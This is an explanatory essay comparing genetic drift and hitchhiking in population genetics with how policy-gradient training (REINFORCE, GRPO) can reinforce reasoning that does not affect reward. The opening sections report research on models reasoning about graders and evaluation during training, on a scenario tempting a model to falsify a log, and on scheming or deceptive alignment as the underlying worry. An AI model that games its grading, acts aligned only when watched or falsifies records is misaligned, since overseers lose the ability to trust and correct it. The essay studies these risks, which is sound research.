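# Genetic drift and genetic hitchhiking as analogies for incidental reinforcement in AI training

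## Incidental computations, policy-gradient training and the genetic comparison

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the task is a maths problem with a known answer, and most of the model's many attempts reach it. In a quarter of the attempts, the model also writes a line saying that the grader will probably check only the final figure. The line plays no part in the algebra, and attempts with it succeed exactly as often as attempts without it. But whenever it appears in a successful attempt, the algorithm strengthens it along with the rest of the attempt. After ten thousand rounds, does the model write the line more often, less often, or about as often as before?

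Population geneticists have long studied a similar question. A gene variant with no effect on survival or reproduction can still spread to every member of a population. This can happen through chance differences in which individuals leave offspring (genetic drift), or because the variant sits near a helpful one on the same chromosome (genetic hitchhiking). Several recent papers on AI training borrow the mathematics of drift, but whether it applies depends on details of how training works.

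### Unrewarded reasoning and scheming

Something close to the example has happened. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their word for reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Metagaming became more common over training in both capability and alignment tests. The rate of a narrower kind, remarks that the model is facing an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although this part of training included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, where the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant.

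Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that those remarks were not incidental and that such reasoning is broadly useful for getting high reward, in which case training selected it in the ordinary way. One of their comparisons fits this explanation. In a question-answering test where the model learns that a score above some threshold will block its deployment, it talked more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score blocked deployment, the increase disappeared. An incidental verbal habit would not obviously depend on the rule in this way. The o3 results therefore show that remarks about grading can become more common during training, but they don't show that neutral remarks do.

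There is better evidence that successful attempts include text that contributed little to their success. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained to reason before answering with models trained to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up scoring low on both causal importance and verifiability, the two kinds of training gave similar gains, with final accuracies about 0.05 apart on average. Training reinforced the reasoning text on these tasks even though much of it had done little to earn the reward.

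The underlying worry is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons, such as getting deployed with its goals intact. Such a model would presumably have to think about how training works. *Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a toy model of these dynamics, makes the stronger claim that reasoning aimed at reward is necessary for deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming. A commenter disputes that it is necessary, since a model with a slightly wrong goal might act aligned as part of pursuing that goal, without thinking about reward. Either way, scheming could plausibly develop from remarks about graders.

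Accurately rewarding only correct answers, a developer's obvious defence, discourages habits that lower the reward but not habits that leave it unchanged. Geodesic, an alignment research group, points out that reward functions generally depend neither on a model's internals nor on its written reasoning, so two patterns of thought that lead to the same answer get the same reward. They can still lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

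Which pattern prevails can greatly affect a model's performance. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas et al., 2026) trained a model that contained two policies, Alice and Bob, on Bob's version of a set of questions. The probability of the Bob policy went to 1, and accuracy on Alice's version fell to 0%, though the underlying questions were identical. The variants in that experiment were not neutral, because reward favored the Bob policy. But if chance can determine which pattern prevails when rewards are equal, accurate rewards alone do not determine what a model ends up thinking.

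Chance might also work in the developer's favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility that the extra reasoning a schemer needs would atrophy if it were never used in training, which is also a claim about what training does to a computation that doesn't contribute to reward.

### The policy-gradient update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π_θ, where θ is the model's weights. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a prompt, and its reward, r, is the score it receives. Policy-gradient methods sample rollouts and shift the weights to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable.

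The ancestor of the family is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In current notation the change to the weights after one rollout y on a prompt x is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number, and ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes y more probable. The baseline b is a reference value for the reward, such as the recent average, and the difference r − b is the advantage. The update makes the rollout more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward whatever the baseline, provided it does not depend on the output being evaluated. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a baseline is used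 to reduce the variance of the updates, which is high because each actual update is based on a small set of rollouts.

The formula does not identify which part of the rollout earned the reward. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces the model emits one at a time. A single advantage therefore multiplies the gradient for every token, whether the token belongs to the algebra or to the remark about the grader. Methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, which could in principle give the algebra and the remark different credit. The simpler methods now common for reasoning models don't use this second network.

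It helps to shrink the problem to a single yes-or-no choice. Let p be the probability that the model makes the remark, and let z = log(p/(1−p)) be its log-odds. Let y now equal 1 if the remark appears in a rollout and 0 if it does not. For a choice of this kind Williams showed that the gradient is simply y − p, so

Δz = α (r − b)(y − p)

### GRPO on a group of four

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model, and variations on it remain in use. JetBrains' coding model went through one, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and compares them with one another:

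A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In an example with four rollouts on the maths problem, three are right and earn a reward of 1, and one is wrong and earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.577, and the wrong one has −0.75/0.433 = −1.732. In this example, p is 0.25 and the remark happens to appear in one of the correct rollouts. The last column below gives each rollout's contribution to the change in z, averaged over the group, with α set to 1 to keep the numbers readable.

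| Rollout | Reward | Remark? | Advantage | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | +0.577 | +0.108 |
| 2 | 1 | no | +0.577 | −0.036 |
| 3 | 1 | no | +0.577 | −0.036 |
| 4 | 0 | no | −1.732 | +0.108 |

The total is +0.144, which raises p from 0.25 to about 0.28. Half of the upward push comes from a failed rollout that didn't contain the remark, because making that rollout less likely also makes leaving out the remark less likely.

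If the remark had appeared in the incorrect rollout instead, z would have fallen by 0.433 and p would have dropped to about 0.18. The changes in z cancel on average, because there were three chances of a small rise and one of a larger fall. But this single update still changed p, without any evidence that the remark was useful. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and p would not have changed.

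The example gives the remark its own adjustable log-odds, whereas a real model spreads every behaviour over shared weights. It also leaves out parts of full GRPO, which limits how far one batch can move the policy and usually subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. In its standard form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, so a remark in a long solution gets a weaker push per token than the same remark in a short one.

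The quantities are much larger in practice. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled a group of G = 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions at every step, for a batch size B of 512. Training ran for 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. The reward was based on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as training without constraints on the reasoning process itself, which is the condition under which incidental text can be reinforced along with a correct answer.

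### The genetic vocabulary

A gene variant, or allele, is one of the forms a gene can take. Its frequency is the share of the gene's copies in the population that have that form. A variant is neutral if it doesn't affect how many offspring its carriers leave. It reaches fixation when its frequency is 1 and no alternatives remain. Linkage means that variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Recombination, the shuffling of chromosome segments when parents form eggs and sperm, gradually breaks up these associations.

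The comparison with training pairs these terms off roughly as follows. Each row is a hypothesis to be tested.

| In a population | In training | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gene variant | A way of behaving, such as making the remark | A behaviour may have no clear boundaries |
| Frequency of the variant | Probability that a rollout shows the behaviour | The probability may differ from prompt to prompt |
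| One generation | One update | An update may change far less than a generation does |
| Sampled parents | Sampled rollouts | Rollouts adjust the model and do not replace it |
| Linkage | Shared credit within a rollout, or shared parameters | These are two mechanisms, and may act differently |
| Recombination | Fresh rollouts that pair the remark with other content | Shared parameters may keep the pairing in place |

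The fourth row looks the weakest. In the Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift, each generation is a fresh random sample of the one before. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds an exact match for this in a different kind of training, where each new model learns from a sample of its predecessor's output, although real networks add a measurable bias. Policy-gradient training instead keeps the old weights, adjusts them slightly using a small learning rate, and discards the rollouts.

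One word in this literature causes endless trouble. In stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that move partly at random, a typical equation for a frequency p is

dp = F(p) dt + σ(p) dW

where dW is random noise and σ(p) sets its size. Mathematicians call F(p), the predictable part, the drift. Geneticists use "drift" for the random part. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable rewards, has both senses in one passage: sampling a finite group of rollouts causes "genetic drift", which makes learning fluctuate around a "deterministic mean-field drift". Machine-learning writers have a third use, for a policy's gradual movement away from its reference model, and Lambert describes the usual penalty as a guard against drift of that sort. "Expected change" is a safer name for F(p), and it leaves "genetic drift" free for the noise.

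### Five answers

Researchers and commentators give five different accounts of what happens to the remark. The first is that incidental computations average out, because training pushes a remark unrelated to reward down as much as up. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, accept that this balance holds among equally correct answers under GRPO, but argue that sampling noise will still carry one of them to fixation, as genetic drift does. The third account is that the pushes don't balance. According to Geodesic's analyses and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), the more common of two equally rewarded variants gets the larger expected update and so reinforces itself. The fourth account, hitchhiking, is that incidental computations become more common along with whatever training does reward. The most vivid example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins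 came from* (2026), which traces the frequent use of goblin metaphors to the reward for one optional "Nerdy" personality, from which the metaphors spread to responses without that personality. The fifth account is that training is too unlike evolution for any of these comparisons to apply, since a model is a single set of weights that is continually adjusted and leaves no offspring.

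## When a neutral gene variant fixes by chance

Darwin wrote that variations "neither useful nor injurious" would either keep fluctuating or eventually become fixed, but didn't explain how they would become fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces much of the answer to A.C. and A.L. Hagedoorn, who pointed out in 1921 that often only a small part of a species becomes the parents of the next generation. If chance determines which members reproduce, variety shrinks even when no variant has an advantage. R.A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics, then expressed the idea mathematically. They apparently agreed on what drift is but disagreed for decades about how much it matters in nature.

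A common illustration of drift is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A small sample may well have different proportions of colours from the urn. This counts as drift because colour doesn't affect which balls the person draws. If the person could see and preferred red, it would be selection, even if the sample happened to contain less red than the urn. On this view, which the philosopher Roberta Millstein defends, drift and selection have different causes but can have the same outcome.

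### The Wright-Fisher model

The Wright-Fisher model extends the urn to a series of generations. A population has N copies of a gene, and a fraction p of them are variant A. The model makes each copy in the next generation by drawing one at random from the current generation, recording its variant, and putting it back. After N draws, the new generation replaces the old one and the process repeats.

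Flies and people carry two copies of most genes, so the classic papers use 2N for the number of copies in N individuals. Here N and N_e count gene copies, so 2N in those papers becomes N, and 4N becomes 2N.

The number of A copies in the new generation, k, follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N−k)!)] p^k (1−p)^(N−k)

Its mean is Np and its variance is Np(1−p). Dividing by N to get frequencies, as UBC's *Genetic drift*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, does, gives

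expected change in p = 0

variance of the change in p = p(1−p)/N

With N = 100 and p = 0.25, the next generation has 25 copies of A on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the frequency typically moves by about 0.043 in one generation. With N = 10,000, it typically moves by about 0.0043.

Each generation samples from the frequency that the last one happened to reach, and the original frequency has no further influence. The tutorial for evolved, a teaching package for the programming language R, shows one such run with 64 gene copies. The frequency of A starts at 0.25 and over the next five generations goes to 0.17, 0.22, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.08. Over many tosses of a coin, the share of heads tends to settle near the coin's bias, but here the bias itself changes after every round of tosses, so there is no fixed value to settle near.

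### Why one variant always takes over

Without new mutations or migrants, a population that reaches p = 0 (no copies of A) or p = 1 (only copies of A) stays there, because the next generation has no other copies to draw from. Mathematicians call such values absorbing.

The variance formula shows that every population gets to one of them. Consider the quantity p(1−p), which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Because the expected change in p is zero, the average of p(1−p) falls each generation by exactly the variance of the change, p(1−p)/N. So each generation removes a fraction 1/N of what remains, and after t generations the expected value is

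p(1−p) × (1 − 1/N)^t

This average shrinks towards zero. With N = 100, it has halved after 69 generations, and after 1,000 it is less than 1/20,000 of its starting value. It can be that close to zero only if the variant's frequency has reached 0 or 1 in nearly every population.

The probability that A fixes follows from the same zero expected change. The average frequency of A across many populations stays at p. Eventually, the frequency in each population is either 1 or 0, so the average equals the share of populations in which A has fixed. That share must therefore be p. Stratton (2008), in *Genetics of Small Populations*, reaches the same answer through ancestry. All the copies in a population eventually descend from a single original copy, and under neutrality each original copy is equally likely to be that ancestor. If three of eight original copies are red, red fixes with probability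 3/8.

A new neutral variant starts as one of N gene copies, so its chance of fixation is 1/N. Carr (2025), in *Genetic Drift of rare neutral alleles in multiple populations*, simulated 100 populations of 20 gene copies, each starting with one copy of a new neutral variant. The expected number of fixations is 100 × 1/20 = 5, and in Carr's run exactly five populations fixed the variant. Most of the others lost it before generation 50. In the last population to fix it, its frequency varied widely above and below one half before fixation.

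### How long it takes

Motoo Kimura, a Japanese geneticist, made problems like this much easier by treating the frequency as a continuous quantity that changes a little in each generation. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, starts from a simple consistency condition. Let u(p) be the probability that a variant now at frequency p eventually fixes. One generation later the frequency will be slightly different, but the probability of eventual fixation, averaged over all the places it might have moved to, must still be u(p). If M is the expected change per generation and V its variance, this condition becomes

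M u′(p) + ½ V u″(p) = 0, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1

For a neutral variant, M is zero, so u″ is also zero and u is a straight line from 0 to 1. This again gives u(p) = p.

The average time until fixation or loss, T(p), obeys nearly the same equation. The only difference is that one generation passes with each step, so the right-hand side is −1 instead of 0. With M = 0 and V = p(1−p)/N this becomes T″ = −2N/(p(1−p)), and the solution that is zero at both ends is

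T(p) = −2N [p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives these averages, in generations:

| Starting frequency | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 139 | 13,863 |
| One quarter | 112 | 11,247 |
| A single copy | 11 | 20 |

For a variant that is already common, the average wait until it fixes or disappears is a hundred times as long in a population with a hundred times as many gene copies. For a variant that starts as a single copy, the average hardly depends on population size, because most such variants are lost, usually quickly. Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, studied the time to fixation alone, leaving out the variants that disappear. For a new neutral variant that fixes, the average is about 2N generations, or 20,000 when N is 10,000. The times vary widely, with a standard deviation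 of about 1.1N according to Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation*.

Population size affects how long a neutral variant at a given frequency takes to fix, but not its chance of fixing. In a large population, fixation can take so long that the variant's frequency hardly seems to change.

### Effective population size

Real organisms don't reproduce like balls from an urn. Some leave many offspring and others leave none, and numbers rise and fall. Geneticists handle this by asking how big an ideal Wright-Fisher population would have to be to show the same amount of drift. That number is the effective population size, N_e. The version that matters most here is the variance effective size, which comes directly from the one-step variance:

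N_e = p(1−p) / (variance of the change in p)

Researchers often measure the change over several generations. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* (2026), a simulation study of fruit flies, started neutral markers at a frequency of one half and recorded how far their frequencies had moved after ten generations. Dividing the average squared movement by 0.25 gives F, and N_e = −g / ln(1−F) over g generations. Markers that typically moved by 0.154 in ten generations would imply an N_e of about 100, whatever the actual number of flies.

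The most direct way to lower N_e is to make reproduction more unequal. Suppose each of N copies leaves one descendant copy on average, with variance V_o between copies. For organisms with one copy of each gene, UBC gives

N_e = N / V_o

In the Wright-Fisher model, V_o is very close to 1, so N_e equals N. If V_o rises to 5, 100 copies drift as much as 20 would in that model. If one copy is the parent of the entire next generation, N_e is 1. When every copy leaves exactly one descendant, V_o is zero, N_e is infinite and there is no drift, even in a tiny population. Drift therefore comes from random variation in reproduction, though small populations are its most familiar setting.

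In species with two sexes, unequal breeding can greatly reduce a population's effective size. If 1,000 females breed with a single male, half of every offspring's genes come from him. By the standard formula for unequal sex ratios, the effective size is about 8 gene copies, out of 2,002. Stratton also cites an estimate of 69 for the variance in egg number among salmon, which gives 1,000 spawning fish an effective size of about 113 copies instead of 2,000. Selection can add to the inequality, since variants linked to a favoured gene rise or fall in frequency with it.

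Changes in population size over time also matter, and the worst generations count most. Each generation removes a fraction 1/N of the remaining variation, so what has to be averaged is 1/N and not N. This makes the long-run N_e the harmonic mean of the sizes:

N_e = t / (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_t)

If a population has 1,000 copies in nine generations and 10 in one, the ordinary average is 901, but the harmonic mean is 10 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 92. The UBC slides have a more extreme case, in which a population goes from a billion individuals to two and back to a billion. The ordinary average is about 667 million individuals, but the effective size is six. The variants lost in the bottleneck don't return when the population grows back.

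### Buri's flies

Peter Buri, a student of Wright's, tested the theory in an experiment published in 1956. He kept 212 populations of fruit flies, in two series, and described them as "very small completely isolated subunits" of one large population. In the series that Stratton describes, 107 populations each began with 8 males and 8 females. Every founder carried one copy of each of two eye-colour variants, bw and bw75, so each population started with 32 gene copies, half of each variant. The combinations of variants gave different eye colours, so Buri could tell which variants a fly carried by looking at it. In each generation he counted the flies and took 8 males and 8 females as the next parents.

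Buri also checked that the variants were neutral. He set up large populations of about 1,000 to 2,000 flies with the two variants at equal frequencies and found no systematic change in those frequencies over several weeks.

The small populations diverged within one generation. Most still had middling numbers of bw75 copies, but one had only 7 and another had 22. By generation 10, some had lost bw75 altogether and others had lost bw. By generation 19, when the experiment ended, many more had fixed one variant or the other. Although the populations had started identical and lived under the same conditions, a variant that became fixed in one could disappear from another.

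The result went in the predicted direction, but drift was considerably faster than the number of flies would suggest. The average share of flies carrying both variants fell from 0.514 in generation 1 to 0.183 in generation 19. In a Wright-Fisher population with 32 gene copies, it should still have been about 0.28. Stratton calculates that a population of 9.2 flies, or 18.4 gene copies, would produce the observed fall. The estimate depends somewhat on the method. Slides from the University of Mainz (2013) plot data from 105 of the populations against a curve for 23 copies, which is still fewer than 32.

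Stratton doesn't know exactly why the effective population size (N_e) was 9.2 flies instead of 16. The sex ratio can't be the reason, because the formula for it gives an N_e of 16 when there are 8 males and 8 females. Unequal family sizes are a more likely explanation. That would require a variance in offspring number of about 4.7, compared with about 2 in an ideal population, and it seems plausible that some flies in a crowded vial had far more surviving offspring than others.

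### When selection also acts

Kimura's equation can handle a variant with a real advantage or disadvantage. If carriers reproduce at a rate 1+s relative to the others, the expected change per generation is M = s p(1−p), while V is still p(1−p)/N. The solution is

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

If N_e differs from N, it replaces N in both exponents. As s approaches zero, the formula reduces to u = p. Kimura's general solution depends only on M and V, so it applies to both sexual and asexual organisms.

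A new favourable variant has surprisingly poor prospects. Setting p = 1/N in a large population gives a fixation probability of about 2s, which J.B.S. Haldane had already found in 1927 by a different route. Lecture notes from ICTS, the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in India, set out the reasoning. A copy's line of descent dies out if the line of every one of its offspring dies out. So if P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances of leaving 0, 1, 2 or more offspring, the chance of extinction E satisfies

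E = P₀ + P₁E + P₂E² + …

If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1+s, the chance of survival, 1−E, is roughly 2s for small s. A variant with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time. Most of these losses happen early, since a single copy has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring in the first generation. If the variant reaches 100 copies in a population of 10,000, its chance of fixation is 86% by Kimura's formula.

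Kimura also let the variant's advantage vary at random over time. If the advantage averages zero, the fixation probability is still p. If it averages slightly more than zero but varies a lot, the variant can die out even in a very large population. In one of Kimura's examples, a variant that starts at 1% and has an average advantage equal to a tenth of that advantage's variance has only about a 3% chance of fixing.

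### Nearly neutral variants

Few variants have an effect of exactly zero. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta proposed that many mutations are slightly harmful, and she later added slightly beneficial ones. The HSTalks lecture *The neutral and nearly neutral theories of molecular evolution* explains that selection on such variants is about as strong as drift, so both affect what happens to them. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, gives drift a strength of 1/N_e and selection a strength of s, so the strength of selection relative to drift is N_e s. When the size of s is much smaller than 1/N_e, the variant behaves almost as if it were neutral, whether it is harmful or beneficial.

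The table compares a variant that lowers reproduction by 0.1% (s = −0.001) with a neutral variant and one that raises reproduction by 0.1%, in ideal populations of two sizes.

| Chance of fixation | s = −0.001 | s = 0 | s = +0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100, from one copy | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 |
| N = 100, from one half | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| N = 10,000, from one copy | 4 in a trillion | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
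| N = 10,000, from one half | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.99995 |

In the small population, the harmful variant is nearly as likely to fix as a neutral one. In the large population, the same variant with the same effect on reproduction has essentially no chance of fixing from a single copy. Even when it starts at a frequency of one half, it fixes only about one time in 22,000.

The dividing line is 1/N_e because selection and drift build up at different rates over time. In any single generation, drift is the stronger force in both populations. At a frequency of one half, selection lowers the harmful variant's frequency by 0.00025 per generation. Drift typically moves it by 0.05 in the small population and by 0.005 in the large one, which is still twenty times as much. But the effect of selection grows in proportion to time, while drift's random moves partly cancel and grow only with the square root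 of time. In the large population, selection's effect matches drift's after about 400 generations, long before the 14,000 or so that drift alone would need to fix a variant. In the small population, this would take 40,000 generations, and drift usually fixes one variant or the other in about 139.

When Ns is small, there is a handy approximation for how much selection changes the odds:

u(p) ≈ p + N s p(1−p)

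Kimura credits the underlying observation to the geneticist Alan Robertson. The second term is N times the change that selection produces in the first generation, so selection acts for roughly N generations before drift fixes or eliminates the variant. For the harmful variant in the population of 100, the second term is 100 × 0.00025 = 0.025, the gap between 0.475 and 0.5 in the table.

The same reasoning predicts how fast species accumulate such changes. If each gene copy mutates at a rate μ per generation, a population produces Nμ new variants each generation. If they are neutral, each fixes with probability 1/N, so new variants become fixed at rate μ whatever the population size. This is a central result of Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that many mutations have little or no effect. For mutations with s = −0.001, however, the rate falls from about 90% of μ with 100 copies to practically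 zero with 10,000, so slightly harmful changes should build up mainly in species with small effective populations.

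## When a neutral gene variant rides along with a selected one

Kimura's formulas describe one gene at a time and leave out the effects of neighbouring genes. But parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so when a favourable mutation spreads, nearby neutral variants spread with it. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, cites bacterial research published in 1951, in which the frequencies of neutral markers changed suddenly as favourable mutations took over a culture. The markers and mutations spread together because there was no recombination between them in those cultures. In most animals and plants, recombination limits the effect, and Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated by how much.

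### One sweep, step by step

Their simplest model has N chromosomes, one per individual. At a neutral site, some chromosomes carry variant A and the rest carry variant a. At a second site nearby, a mutation produces a single copy of a favourable variant, B, whose carriers reproduce at 1+s times the rate of the others. Suppose B is not lost by chance in the first few generations and eventually spreads until every chromosome carries it. Geneticists now call this a selective sweep.

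If B happens to arise on a chromosome with a, at first every carrier of B also carries a. Without recombination, this never changes. B spreads through the whole population, a spreads with it, and A disappears, although A did its carriers no harm.

Recombination can change whether A is on the same chromosome as B. When a chromosome with B pairs with one that lacks it, the offspring's chromosome has probability r of taking B from one parent and the neutral variant from the other. These exchanges matter mostly early in the sweep. Later, nearly every partner also carries B and descends from the same first carrier, so recombination changes little.

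To put a number on this, let x be the frequency of B, which grows according to dx/dt = s x(1−x). A line of descent within the B group picks up a neutral variant from outside the group at rate r(1−x) per generation. Adding this up over the whole sweep, from x = 1/N to x = 1, gives (r/s) ln N. So the probability that a chromosome at the end of the sweep still has the first carrier's neutral variant by unbroken descent is about

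y = e^(−(r/s) ln N) = N^(−r/s)

If A starts at frequency p, it rises to p + y(1−p) when B arises beside it and falls to p(1−y) when B arises beside a. Maynard Smith and Haigh approximate 1−y as (r/s) ln N for small r/s.

Geneticists usually measure neutral diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ. A sweep makes two copies identical if both trace back to the first carrier without an exchange, which has probability y². The share of diversity lost is therefore

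loss ≈ y² = N^(−2r/s)

LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection* writes the same quantity as e^(−rτ), where τ, the length of the sweep in generations, is about 2 ln N / s. Strong selection shortens the sweep and leaves less time for recombination, so the ratio r/s matters more than r or s alone.

### How far the effect reaches

Take a mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million chromosomes. The sweep lasts about 2,800 generations. With a typical recombination rate of one in 100 million per base (one letter of DNA) per generation, the outcome at two distances looks like this, for a neutral variant that starts at 50%:

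| Distance from the mutation | r/s | Variant's final frequency if linked to the mutation | Final frequency if its alternative was linked | Diversity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bases | 0.01 | 94% | 6% | 76% |
| 100,000 bases | 0.1 | 63% | 37% | 6% |

Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact calculation for the nearer site agrees with the short formula to within a tenth of a percentage point. Population size has little effect because only its logarithm appears in the formula. With 10,000 chromosomes instead of a million, the loss at the nearer site would be 83% instead of 76%. According to *Selective Sweeps* (Stephan, 2019), later models that include genetic drift give almost the same answers, because a strongly selected variant spreads too fast for drift to matter much.

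The model predicts that hitchhiking usually takes a neutral variant most of the way to fixation and then stops. Complete fixation requires that no recombinant chromosome survives, so r has to be roughly as small as 1/N. Maynard Smith and Haigh checked this by simulating 200 chromosomes and a favourable variant with a 30% advantage. The competing neutral variant disappeared in 16 of 35 completed sweeps when r was 1%, but in only 2 of 37 when r was 5%.

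LibreTexts fits the sweep formula to malaria parasites from Thailand that had evolved drug resistance through a gene called dhfr. Several markers very close to the gene show no diversity, and diversity recovers with distance as the formula predicts. The best fit gives a sweep lasting only about 40 generations. At the parasite's recombination rate, diversity would recover to half its normal level about 17,000 bases from the gene.

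### Genetic draft

A single sweep affects a small region once. John Gillespie, a population geneticist, asked what happens to a neutral variant when sweeps keep occurring near it, each starting on a random chromosome. Suppose for simplicity that linkage is complete. The next favourable mutation arises beside A with probability p, in which case A goes to 1, and otherwise A goes to 0. The average change is

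p(1−p) + (1−p)(−p) = 0

and its variance is p(1−p). Apart from the missing factor of 1/N, these are the formulas for genetic drift in the Wright-Fisher model. Where linkage is incomplete, the average is still zero and the variance is y²p(1−p).

Gillespie called this process genetic draft. If sweeps near the site start at a rate of ρ per generation, the variances from drift and draft add up, and the effective population size follows from

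1/N_e = 1/N + ρy²

With one fully linked sweep every 10,000 generations, a population of 1,000 copies has an N_e of 909, so most of the random change still comes from ordinary drift. A population of a million has an N_e of only 9,901, and N_e can't exceed 10,000 however large the population gets. This is why *The neutral theory in an infinite population* (Gillespie, 2000) claims that something resembling genetic drift persists even when the population is infinite. Drift comes from sampling a finite number of parents, so it averages out in a large enough population. Genetic draft doesn't, because it depends on which chromosome a favourable mutation happens to occur on, and only one chromosome gets the mutation however many there are.

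Neutral diversity is roughly proportional to N_e, so it levels off as well. It could even fall in very large populations, because they produce more favourable mutations and so more sweeps. In an exchange with the philosopher Robert Skipper (Skipper and Gillespie 2004, in *Molecular Evolution Activities*), Gillespie describes draft as a fairly constant force whatever the population size and agrees that drift can overwhelm it in small populations. The claim depends on how fast the rate of sweeps rises with N. In Gillespie's models, the rate rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

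Using the same N_e for draft and drift hides differences between them. Drift changes a common variant's frequency in tiny steps, while a closely linked sweep can take it from 50% to nearly 0% or 100% almost instantly by comparison. For this reason, *Genetic Drift in an Infinite Population* (2000), also by Gillespie, replaces Kimura's continuous approximation with a model that uses jumps. The effect of a good genetic background also compounds over generations because offspring inherit it, whereas they don't inherit a parent's luck in having many offspring. In the simulations in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, diversity declines at the ordinary drift rate at first and then faster, so no single N_e reproduces both phases. Neher (2013), in *Genetic Draft, Selective Interference, and Population Genetics of Rapid Adaptation*, considers it unfortunate to summarise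 draft by a smaller N_e, since this suggests that a rescaled neutral model is accurate.

### Lewontin's paradox

Hitchhiking attracted attention because of a puzzle that Richard Lewontin described in 1974. Neutral theory predicts that diversity grows in proportion to population size, but abundant species are only slightly more diverse than scarce ones. Antarctic krill are an extreme case. A University of Utah lecture estimates that there are 100 trillion or more and, using a deliberately low population figure, calculates a neutral diversity of about 10,000 for their mitochondrial DNA. Two sequences can't differ at more than all of their sites, so the result implies that two krill should differ almost as much as random sequences would. They actually differ at about 3% of the relevant sites.

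Maynard Smith and Haigh called their work a "last ditch attempt" to reconcile such observations with neutral theory, and thought it partly successful. They estimated that increasing a population from 10,000 to 100 million would make neutral diversity last 10,000 times as long if drift alone removed it, but only about four times as long if hitchhiking did too. They acknowledged that the most uncertain input to this estimate was the rate of favourable substitutions.

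There is good evidence that linked selection reduces diversity within some genomes. In fruit flies, diversity is much lower where recombination is rare, and differences in mutation rate don't seem to explain this. LibreTexts fits a model of repeated sweeps to the fly data and finds that about one sweep per million bases every million generations would be enough to produce this pattern. By that fit, diversity is roughly 60% of its neutral level where recombination is typical and 13% where it is a tenth as frequent. But background selection, in which selection removes harmful mutations along with neutral variants on the same chromosomes, fits the same data about equally well. In humans, background selection may explain nearly all of linked selection's effect on diversity. *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection* found that adding sweeps to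 a model of background selection didn't improve its predictions.

Linked selection can resolve the paradox only if it removes enough diversity. *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* argued that its influence is widespread. But Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size suggests natural selection*, compared diversity with newly estimated population sizes in 172 groups of animals and concluded that current models of linked selection can't reduce diversity nearly enough. LibreTexts cites an estimate that linked selection removes 77 to 89% of neutral diversity in fruit flies, where its effects are unusually clear. That is a reduction by a factor of between four and nine, and the gap in a species like krill is many thousands of times larger.

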